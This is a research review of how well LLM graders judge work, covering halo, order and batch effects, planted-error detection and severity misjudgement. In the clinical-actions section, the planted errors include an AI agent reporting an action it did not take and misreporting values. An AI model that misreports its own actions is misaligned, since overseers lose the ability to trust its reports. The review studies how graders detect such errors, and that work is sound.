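GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the human scores for willingness to communicate far better than its own score for willingness did. Someone who chose a grader by its correlation with human scores would therefore prefer one that ignored the criterion and reported its general impression. The correlation of 0.34 may be low because GPT-4.1 misunderstood willingness to communicate, or because it judged willingness more independently of overall quality than the human raters did.

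Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether graders could find the strengths and weaknesses within a single essay. They put all ten criteria on a common scale, calculated each essay's average, and counted a criterion as a weakness if its score was unusually far below that average. This removes any general impression that affects every criterion equally. They scored the results with a measure that rewards finding real weaknesses and penalises false ones more heavily. The maximum is 100, and a grader that flagged every criterion would get about 12.

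GPT-4.1 averaged 34 on weaknesses, Llama 31 and Qwen 28, while a single human rater averaged 31. On strengths, Llama averaged 36, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 32, and the human rater 35. By this test, the LLMs could tell criteria apart about as well as one trained person, though the average of two people's scores did better. The comparison slightly favours the human rater, whose scores form part of the reference. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each criterion afterwards.

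### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

If grading a whole rubric at once creates illusory halo, grading each criterion separately might be more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models judged 5,003 submission–criterion pairs from about 1,000 submissions, which came from nine sets of essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues.

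Neither method was generally better. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points of each other. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. The whole rubric raised exact agreement on the ELLIPSE essays by English learners from 14.1% to 20.0% for Luna and by 6.1 points for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on a set of long answers and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of chatbot replies. Only the two gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

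The method still changed many individual verdicts. Two whole-rubric runs agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the criterion-by-criterion run, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two methods' main runs were eight days apart, so changes to the models could explain part of the difference.

The study measured accuracy, not halo, but its ELLIPSE results hint at a halo effect. With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion but rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax, from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology. Accuracy could have become more even because a shared impression pulled the criterion scores together. If the human raters had a similar impression, this would also bring Luna's scores closer to theirs. A simpler explanation is that Luna became less severe, since its average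 score went from 1.28 levels too low to 1.05 levels too low.

A halo effect can also come from information outside the work. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gave chatbots mock court cases and varied the prestige of an expert witness's institution. The change in prestige shifted the rated likelihood of a death sentence, on a ten-point scale, by 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.6 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking, compared with 1.5 in an earlier human benchmark. These small differences could be noise, because ratings within models ranged from 3 to 9. Sentencing is also a very different task from marking essays.

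### Contrast effects

Human markers can reduce halo by scoring one part of every application before moving on to the next part, as *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a study of university admissions, recommends. This separates the scoring of each applicant's parts, but markers then read many answers to the same question in a row, and each answer can influence how they score the others.

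*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes two ways that earlier essays can influence the next score. Under a contrast effect, an essay looks better after a weak one and worse after a strong one. Under an assimilation effect, the score moves towards the earlier ones, so an essay benefits from following strong work. The study found assimilation rather than contrast among its human raters.

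The order of marking can affect grades even without halo or contrast effects. Wang, Pei and Li examined more than 30 million grades in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias and System-Induced Surname Initial Disparity*. Canvas, a platform for university courses, lists students alphabetically by default. When markers followed that order, students with surnames near the start of the alphabet got about 0.6 points more out of 100 than those near the end. The pattern reversed for markers who worked from Z to A, so differences between the students can't explain it. Markers may become harsher as they tire, whatever the quality of the previous script.

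An LLM that grades each submission in a separate call can't have these effects, because its response depends on the prompt and random sampling, and neither contains information about the previous submission. Using a separate call for each criterion of each submission also prevents halo effects in which one score influences another. No human marker can separate their judgments in both ways. This protection disappears if the user grades submissions one after another in the same chat, because the earlier work and grades become part of the prompt.

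Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested this with Grok 4.1 Fast and 50 reports from a graduate course in software engineering. Grok graded the reports separately, then in alphabetical order in one continuous conversation, then in reverse order in another. The researchers repeated each procedure three times and averaged the grades.

The grades from both conversations differed significantly from the separate grades, and the order of the students changed too. The researchers measured the change in order with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades preserve every student's relative standing. The correlation was 0.37 between alphabetical and separate grading and 0.51 between reverse and separate grading. When Grok graded all 180 of the course's reports separately several times, the lowest correlation between any two runs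 was 0.67.

Reversing the order of the reports made no significant difference to the grades overall (p = 0.151), but this doesn't rule out a contrast effect. Each report follows different ones when the order is reversed, so contrast would raise some grades and lower others, and these changes could cancel out. The correlation between grades in the two orders was only 0.53, so many reports changed their relative standing. Contrast, assimilation and random variation could each have caused this. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether a report's grade depends on the quality of the reports just before it.

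Separate grading also seemed better at finding weak work, but there were too few weak reports to support a conclusion. It placed 42% of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower in its bottom fifth, compared with 33% for alphabetical order and 25% for reverse order. These percentages are consistent with 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12.

An earlier grade might influence a later one even when the grader doesn't see the earlier work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined systems in which a writer revises a text and a grader scores each version from 0 to 5. The researchers kept the text the same and added a note with a random earlier score between 0 and 3.99. The score carried no information about quality, so any effect on the new grade was an error. They conclude that earlier scores compromise the grader's independence. The note also described the text as a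 revision and gave the attempt number, so the full effect isn't due to the score alone.

### Several submissions in one prompt

Users also put several submissions in one prompt to save money. A template in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), for example, lists numbered student answers and includes an instruction to grade each one "independently". The instruction can't guarantee independence, because the model's context still contains all the other answers and the scores it has already written.

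There is little evidence on how this affects student work. A direct test would keep one submission fixed and randomly vary the quality of the others graded with it. Zhou and colleagues did not do this, and neither did the main study of batch grading, *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025). That study was about search results. Three older models rated how relevant passages were to a query from 0 to 3, with up to 90 passages in a prompt.

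The table shows how well the ratings separated relevant from irrelevant passages in a collection about Covid-19, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

| Passages per prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 62 | 62 |
| 30 | 64 | 55 | 60 |
| 90 | 52 | 48 | 45 |

To test whether position was responsible, the researchers had the models rate the passages in 15 random orders. In prompts with 90 passages, the models could barely distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end. In prompts with 30, they could distinguish them fairly consistently throughout. The failure in long prompts therefore depends at least partly on a passage's position, which isn't a contrast effect.

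Another result looks more like contrast. When the passages stayed in the search engine's order, Claude and Nova Pro scored most of them far lower in a batch than alone. The exceptions were the passages at the very front. Search engines put the most promising passages first, so the later ones may have looked worse by comparison. But they also came later in the prompt, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

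Rating passages in batches worked better than rating them singly when the researchers averaged 15 ratings of each passage. With random batches of 30, which gave a passage different neighbours each time, GPT-4o reached 77, Claude 73 and Nova Pro 75, compared with 72, 68 and 70 when each passage was rated on its own. Varying the neighbours may cancel out the effects of any one batch while the model still benefits from comparing passages. The measure ignores severity, however, so a grader could improve on it and still be harsher in a batch than with single submissions.

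## How often do LLM graders catch a fatal flaw?

LLM graders catch anywhere from almost none to almost all of the errors that researchers plant in test submissions, depending on the model, the instructions and the kind of flaw. On research papers, the best systems tested in 2026 caught roughly 60 to 80% of a mix of minor and serious errors. Graders do much worse when the flaw is missing information, and often when they have to check one document against another to find it.

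### How a planted-error test works

In a planted-error test, researchers insert an error into a submission they believe is sound, then give the altered version to the grader. They know what is wrong and where, so they don't need human reviewers, who often disagree, to supply the right answer.

Obvious errors make a test uninformative. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first version of the test was so easy that the models quickly reached the top of the scale. Litvak made it harder partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

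For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models write errors that invalidate a paper's main claims. They started with 623 machine learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. A model listed each paper's claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to undermine it. A fresh run of the same model removed errors that were invalid or too easy. Finally, the model searched each altered paper for the error, and the researchers kept only the errors it missed. This left 39% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and 7% of those from GPT-5. The finished test has 713 altered papers with one error each. People checked 118 of the errors and judged 110 valid.

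Deleting information cleanly is difficult too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. They rejected 55 of the results, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

Studies differ in what they count as a catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that a grader can reject a flawed solution without identifying the flaw. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, therefore used a strict rule. They tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an outdated technical standard, and counted a catch only if the grader said that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Xi and colleagues were more lenient, letting each model return up to ten suspicious passages and counting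 a catch if any of them matched the altered text.

Most of these studies use other LLMs to match a grader's comments with the planted errors, which can add mistakes. Xi and colleagues used an LLM and a comparison of the wording, and checked this method on 253 cases where two people agreed on whether the grader had caught the error. It recognised 62 of the 63 real catches and wrongly counted 6 of the 190 misses as catches. Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

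### Why clean copies matter

Clean copies let researchers measure the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate. Fox and colleagues show why both are needed, using 300 clinical texts, about half of which physicians had labelled as containing an error. Asking the grader to check for completeness raised the detection rate from 88% to 97%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The grader flagged more texts both with and without errors, and was no better at telling them apart.

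Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore compares each flawed case with its own clean copy and reports the difference:

discrimination = detection rate − false alarm rate

Discrimination is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags flawed and sound work equally often. It equals 1 − a − b in the pass-rate correction. In one of Ghafouri's experiments, the graders saw only the final answer of an AI agent that had carried out a task in a patient's health record. They flagged 56% of the correct cases and about the same share of the flawed ones, so their discrimination was about zero.

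The clean copy used to check for false alarms must also be free of errors. Fox and colleagues used LLMs to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A grader that reported one of these would be right, but the test would record a false alarm. The researchers therefore repaired the notes before planting any errors.

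If flaws are rare, most of a grader's warnings can be false even when its false alarm rate is low. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of cases contained an error, only 25% of the strongest grader's warnings would be correct. With errors in 5% of cases, 63% would be correct.

### Research papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) varied the type and severity of errors. They made one clean and three altered copies of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Nearly every altered copy contained four errors: one in a citation, one in the mathematics, one in the reported numbers and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between sections. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion.

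The researchers planted 357 errors and tested 12 systems. The table shows the percentage of errors that four of the systems caught with a short prompt and with a detailed one. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, while the detailed one explained what to check over hundreds of lines. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and look up papers, used Claude Opus 4.7 here.

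| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

With the short prompt, the detection rate varied by about 50 percentage points across models. The detailed prompt helped the weaker models most. It also led Claude Code to write and run 21 multi-line Python scripts on the astrophysics papers, compared with none under the short prompt.

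The researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine learning ones. It combines models from three companies and always runs separate checks of the mathematics, numbers and citations. With a shortened version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. Two small open-weight systems built to review papers caught fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

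The subtle errors include typos and small numerical slips that no one would reject a paper for, so these totals aren't detection rates for fatal flaws. Detection generally rose with severity, but the three strongest systems still caught 57 to 73% of the subtle errors. Some of the errors they missed were more than trivial slips.

Most systems had low false-positive rates, but Zubeldia and colleagues define that rate differently from this report's false alarm rate. Theirs is the share of a system's objections to clean copies that a panel of LLMs or an automatic check found clearly false. Skepthical's rate in astrophysics was 2.8%, yet it raised 106 objections to 15 clean papers, or about seven per paper. Many of these may be real problems in the original preprints. A user who rejected every paper with an objection would still reject nearly all the clean ones, so an objection has to be serious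 as well as correct to justify rejection. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. The checks found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

Xi and colleagues planted errors that are closer to fatal flaws, since each is meant to invalidate a central claim. Five models from 2025 searched the papers for errors and ranked what they found.

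| Model | Error in top 3 passages | Error in top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The rates are low partly because of how the researchers chose the errors. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 53% of its own remaining errors and Gemini found 47% of its own, and the researchers discarded all of these. Keeping them would have produced much higher rates. The results show that models from 2025 missed many serious errors, but they don't show what share the models would miss in ordinary papers.

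The models also ranked the planted error poorly, and none put it first in more than 9% of papers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine passages, while the others returned four or five, which helps explain why GPT-5 and DeepSeek gained most from a longer list. The study had no clean copies, so we don't know how many of the other passages contained real errors.

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the 100 errors, the most of any system. Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak reports a similar top score, 71.6%, from *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems on 74 papers from eight fields.

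Systems that made more comments usually caught more errors. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers, while Reviewer3 made 125 comments. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors with 227 comments, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59 with 310. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so some systems may have caught more errors partly because they objected more readily.

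### Grant proposals

Detection was much lower in a study of grant proposals, which used a smaller model. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six computer science proposals to the EPSRC, a British funding council, and created 42 kinds of flaw. They compared three review designs based on GPT-OSS-20B. One reviewed the whole proposal at once, another went section by section, and the third combined reviews from five personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic.

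The table shows the detection rates that follow from the published counts, with half credit for partial catches.

| Kind of flaw | Whole proposal | Section by section | Five personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

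The reviews mentioned roughly one flaw in five. Reviewing one section at a time worked best for every kind of flaw. The five personas cost more than a single review of the whole proposal but did no better overall. The section-by-section reviews also gave scores about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale. Without a count of false objections to the original proposals, we can't tell how much of their advantage came from closer reading and how much from objecting more often.

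The flaws also differ in importance, since an impossible timeline could be fatal to a proposal but an unexplained acronym wouldn't be. The researchers created mismatches with the funding call by changing the call rather than the proposal. They suggest that the model's training data included many such calls, which made unusual ones easier to detect, so the top row may overstate how well the model finds flaws in a proposal.

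### Clinical actions

Ghafouri's test comes closest to the lethal-dose example of a fatal flaw. AI agents carried out tasks in simulated health records, such as looking up a laboratory result and ordering a drug. Ghafouri took 193 correct sequences of actions, some from the agents and some scripted, and made 416 altered versions, each with one error. Six open-weight LLM graders judged whether each case contained an error. When they could see the actions, the record's responses and the agent's reasoning, they caught 84% of errors on average and wrongly flagged about 6% of correct cases.

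A program with fixed rules and access to the full record checked the same cases. The table compares its results with the majority verdict of the LLM graders.

| Error | Rule-based checker | Majority of LLM graders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
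| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Agent reports an action it didn't take | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the LLM graders caught 97% of the errors, because each did well on the types of error the other tended to miss. The checker never detected a wrong code, while the LLM graders had the most trouble with misreported values. The overall figures depend on the mix of errors in the test, so the checker would score much higher on a test with fewer wrong codes.

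The test can't measure the checker's false alarm rate. Ghafouri counted a case as correct only if it had passed the checker, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on any clean copy. It might on new cases, and a system that accepts warnings from either source would include those false alarms too.

The majority also obscures a dangerous failure by MedGemma 27B, a model trained on medical material. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five graders flagged all nine, including Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model of the same size. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a grader can catch most errors (78% for MedGemma) and still miss some of the errors that matter most.

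### Which flaws do graders miss?

LLM graders' clearest weakness is detecting omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the study's preregistration details. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so we can't calculate a detection rate for them.

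Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a flawed version that either lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one. Eight versions of an LLM grader, all using the same GPT-family model, compared each note with the transcript. Depending on the version, the flawed note got the worse result 79 to 94% of the time when content was added or altered, and 50 to 63% of the time when a fact was omitted. Ties counted as half, so chance is 50%.

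None of the eight caught omissions at a useful rate when given single notes, as they would be in practice. The version that flagged the most notes caught 42% of those with an omission but also flagged 32% of clean ones. A Gemini-family grader did better, catching about 20% of notes with an omission while wrongly flagging no more than 4% of clean ones, but it too was much better at finding added or altered content than omissions. The GPT-family graders had to answer without extended reasoning, so these results may underestimate how well graders that reason at length would do.

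Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. Consistent with this, the grader did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It caught 25 to 37% of omissions, depending on the version, and wrongly flagged 3 to 6% of clean notes.

This could also explain why Ghafouri's graders did well on skipped laboratory checks, which are omissions too. The grader could see an order for a drug, which implies that a check should have come first. But the 95% detection rate overstates how well they did. Their discrimination for this error was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct cases.

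Some flaws can't be found without checking the submission against other sources. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt caught 80% of numerical errors but only 18% of citation errors. Skepthical, which always retrieved the cited papers, caught 47% of citation errors. Claude Code, which could have retrieved them but never did, caught 27%. In machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of citation errors without retrieving anything, probably because it had learned more of that literature in training.

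Graders can miss an error even when they have the evidence to catch it. Misreported values were the hardest error for Ghafouri's graders, even when they could see the correct value. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from graders that had called a case safe, and nine mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Showing the graders the agent's reasoning lowered their discrimination on these errors by 0.18.

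Incomplete reference material can also mislead a grader. Shah and colleagues gave four models two technical standards and an answer that cited the older one. In some conditions, they also gave the models a record of which documents had replaced which. For 24 of the answers, they removed the relevant replacement from the record, so it listed the outdated standard as still in force.

| Model | Caught from the two texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
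|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Detection also fell when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for the first three, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced. An answer key or rubric with gaps might affect a grader the same way, though this experiment didn't test that.

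Models may also miss gaps because they fill them in. When Thorne and colleagues removed the explanations of acronyms or the connecting words between sentences from the grant proposals, no review pointed it out. The researchers think the model inferred the missing meaning from context and so didn't treat the omission as a fault. A model might overlook a logical gap in the same way, by supplying the missing step, but there is less evidence for this. The errors in the test by Xi and colleagues are mostly conceptual, and models missed most of them, but the filtering makes it impossible to tell whether faulty reasoning is harder to detect than other errors.

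### How do human reviewers compare?

Human reviewers miss many serious errors too. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended accepting the paper. Fox and colleagues cite one in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which suggests that human reviewers don't share LLM graders' particular weakness with omissions. But reviewing messages is a different task from reviewing clinical notes, so the comparison is tentative.

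Recchia and colleagues collected flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language, with experts' explanations of the errors. On some of these tasks, experts in early 2025 were still better at finding flaws than the best models tested.

Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues gave their altered papers to human reviewers, so there is no human detection rate to compare with the 71% or the 81%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of Nature-family papers, does compare human and AI reviews, but in a different way. In it, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers and identified the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

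| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but raised important problems more often. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit, which may have led the AI reviewers to leave out minor points. The scientists commonly complained that an AI reviewer called something missing when it was in the paper. LLM graders can therefore report false omissions as well as overlook real ones.

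These figures describe the criticisms that reviewers made. The share of flaws they found is unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained. Overlap between reviewers gives a rough idea of that share. On average, a second human reviewer raised 26% of the criticisms in a human's review, and an AI reviewer raised 27%. But many of the criticisms were minor or matters of judgement, so a reviewer who didn't raise one hadn't necessarily missed a fatal flaw.

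The same researchers built an automatic test from the best criticisms that human experts made of real papers. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of these criticisms when it could list five points per paper and 42% when it could list fifteen. In both cases, an LLM judged about 95% of GPT-5.4's points correct, significant and well supported. A low limit on the number of points can therefore make a grader seem worse at finding flaws than it is.

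### Is the same flaw harder to catch in polished work?

Graders could plausibly miss a fatal flaw more often in strong work or in weak work. In strong work, a good general impression might make a grader less likely to treat the flaw as serious (a halo effect). In weak work, a grader with room for only five or ten criticisms might fill its list with other problems.

The experiments weren't designed to settle this. Xi and colleagues planted errors only in papers that had passed peer review, and Ghafouri planted them only in cases without other known errors. Thorne and colleagues put the same kinds of flaw in proposals that may differ in quality. But six proposals are too few, and the council had decided on only three of them.

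The closest evidence comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who planted several errors of randomly varying severity in each altered paper. A grader was about equally likely to catch an error whether the other errors in the same copy were subtle or blatant, which is mild evidence that one serious problem doesn't distract from another. But a few planted errors don't turn a good paper into a poor one. Every altered copy also had more than one error, so the comparison can't show whether a grader would be more or less likely to catch an error if it were the only one.

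Fox and colleagues' best GPT-family grader scored 69% on omissions when the fact was gone from the whole note, but only 53%, close to chance, when another full mention of it remained. It could therefore be harder to notice that a fact is missing from where it belongs in a thorough note that repeats its important facts. This is only a hint about polished work, because repetition isn't the same as quality.

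A direct test would vary the flaw and the quality of the rest of the submission independently. Researchers could take a strong submission and write a weaker version with clumsier prose, thinner evidence and several minor mistakes, without changing the passage where the flaw will go. They would then make two copies of each version, one with the flaw and one without. Independent experts should confirm that the weaker version is worse but not fatally flawed before the flaw is added, and that the flaw is equally serious in both versions. The grader would judge all four copies in separate calls, and a catch would count only if the grader named the planted flaw.

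Clean copies at both levels of quality are essential. Suppose the grader's task is to say whether a submission should fail because of a fatal flaw, and it gives these results:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the copy with the flaw | 80% | 45% |
| Fails the copy without the flaw | 50% | 5% |
| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The flaw changes the grader's verdict more often in strong work than in weak work. The detection rate is much higher in weak work, but the grader fails half of the weak submissions even without the flaw. The 55% of strong, flawed submissions that pass are still a concern for anyone trying to keep out fatally flawed work. The cause would be a more lenient threshold for strong work, not a failure to detect the flaw, and the two problems need different remedies.

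Such a test would need several hundred flaws. Suppose the true detection rates differ by ten percentage points and the grader catches 40% of the flaws in only one of the two versions. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 310 flaws, each planted in both versions. This is close to the 357 errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. Comparing discrimination instead of detection would take more flaws, because the false alarm rates add uncertainty.

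## Does the grade fall when the flaw has been found?

The grade often doesn't fall, or falls too little. An LLM grader may describe an error correctly, call it critical and still give a score that the rubric reserves for better work. A detection rate based on the grader's comments can therefore overstate how many fatally flawed submissions the grader would reject.

A fatal flaw leads to a low grade only if the grader notices it, recognises how serious it is and gives a score that matches that judgement. If a treatment plan contains a lethal dose, one grader might overlook it, another might mention it as a small inaccuracy, and a third might call it life-threatening but still award 8 out of 10. A reader can't distinguish these failures from the score alone. The grader's written reasons help but are incomplete, because a model's internal state can contain more information about the quality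 of the work than its output does.

### Reviews that stay the same

A grader that misses a flaw should give a paper much the same review with the flaw as without it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this with 133 papers from leading conferences on AI and language processing. They used GPT-4o-mini to create 391 altered versions in which the results, conclusions and main claims no longer fitted together. Some versions presented a correlation as a cause or dropped a condition from a claim. Others added a conclusion that the experiments didn't support, or weakened a result that a conclusion relied on. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

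Twelve automatic reviewers, using models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, assessed the original and altered papers. The researchers measured changes in the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements and the overall score. Faulty reasoning didn't change any of these measures significantly more than harmless edits did, for any reviewer.

Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer to check that their measures could detect a reaction to a planted flaw. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. All three measures detected the reaction. On average, the gap between the effects of flawed and harmless edits was 1.7 standard deviations for the artificial reviewer and at most 0.13 for the real ones.

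The artificial reviewer was unusually steady, though, because it always paraphrased the same review. The real reviewers often changed much of what they wrote after a harmless edit, and that variation could hide an occasional catch. The experiment therefore rules out a strong reaction to faulty reasoning, but some reviewers may have caught a few of the flaws.

The researchers didn't check whether the reviews mentioned the planted flaw, so a reviewer might have noticed it and thought it unimportant. More likely, the reviewers missed it, because they didn't write significantly more about the research logic either.

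Many of the planted flaws weren't fatal. One version claimed that a method beat "all existing models" when the paper had compared it with a narrower group, and another changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about which ones. No human reviewers assessed the altered papers, so we don't know whether people would have reacted more strongly. Some models received shortened papers, which may have left out the altered passage.

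The models are also old. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, newer ones detected most of the planted errors, so it matters more how a grader treats the errors it finds.

### Misjudging how serious a flaw is

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a grader that examined a serious defect and praised it. The grader, from an unnamed family of proprietary models released in 2026, rated software quality on a scale from 1 to 5. One library contained passwords or similar credentials for a live system. Its parsing code also silently discarded every error, so a program that used the library could fail without anyone finding out why. The grader gave the library a 4 and described its error handling as defensive, meaning that it guards against problems. The grader had seen the relevant code and misunderstood its effect, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not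 have helped.

In another case, a service kept reserving memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under sustained load. The grader gave the service 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The grader may have missed the memory leak.

A grader can also take a trivial defect too seriously. Wahi describes a contract whose 36-month term broke the applicable rules and which had a stray semicolon elsewhere. An AI agent reviewing the contract correctly flagged the term, but the LLM grader failed the review because the agent hadn't flagged the fragment with the semicolon.

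These are selected cases from one practitioner's work, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. *RealMath-Eval* gives a better idea of how often graders get the score badly wrong. It contains 224 exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems. Four LLM graders received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and a transcription of the student's work. They were told to analyse the student's work before scoring it. The table shows how often their scores were far from the expert's. The last column gives results for LLM-written solutions to the same problems.

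| Grader | Off by 2 or more points, students | Off by 5 or more points, students | Off by 2 or more points, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 2.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 11.2% | 43.4% |

Two points typically represent a substantial step in the solution. A second person independently marked 50 of the students' solutions, agreeing exactly with the first on 41 and differing by one point on the other nine. Given the sample size, the true rate of disagreements of two points or more could still be as high as about 7%, but that is well below the rate for any of the LLM graders.

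The researchers then examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini was off by at least two points. An LLM proposed a reason for each disagreement, and experts corrected its classifications.

| Source of disagreement | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How heavily to penalise an error | 26 | 40.6% |
| Gaps in the logic | 20 | 31.3% |
| Skipped steps or unusual presentation | 18 | 28.1% |

The researchers had a fourth category for valid alternative methods, but none of the 64 disagreements fell into it.

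In one severity case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labelled this a major error but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Gemini's stated justification was that the later steps were valid given the mistake and deserved partial credit. Teachers often give credit this way, so the principle is reasonable, but the expert treated the mistake as fatal to the later parts of the problem, where the student was analysing the wrong function.

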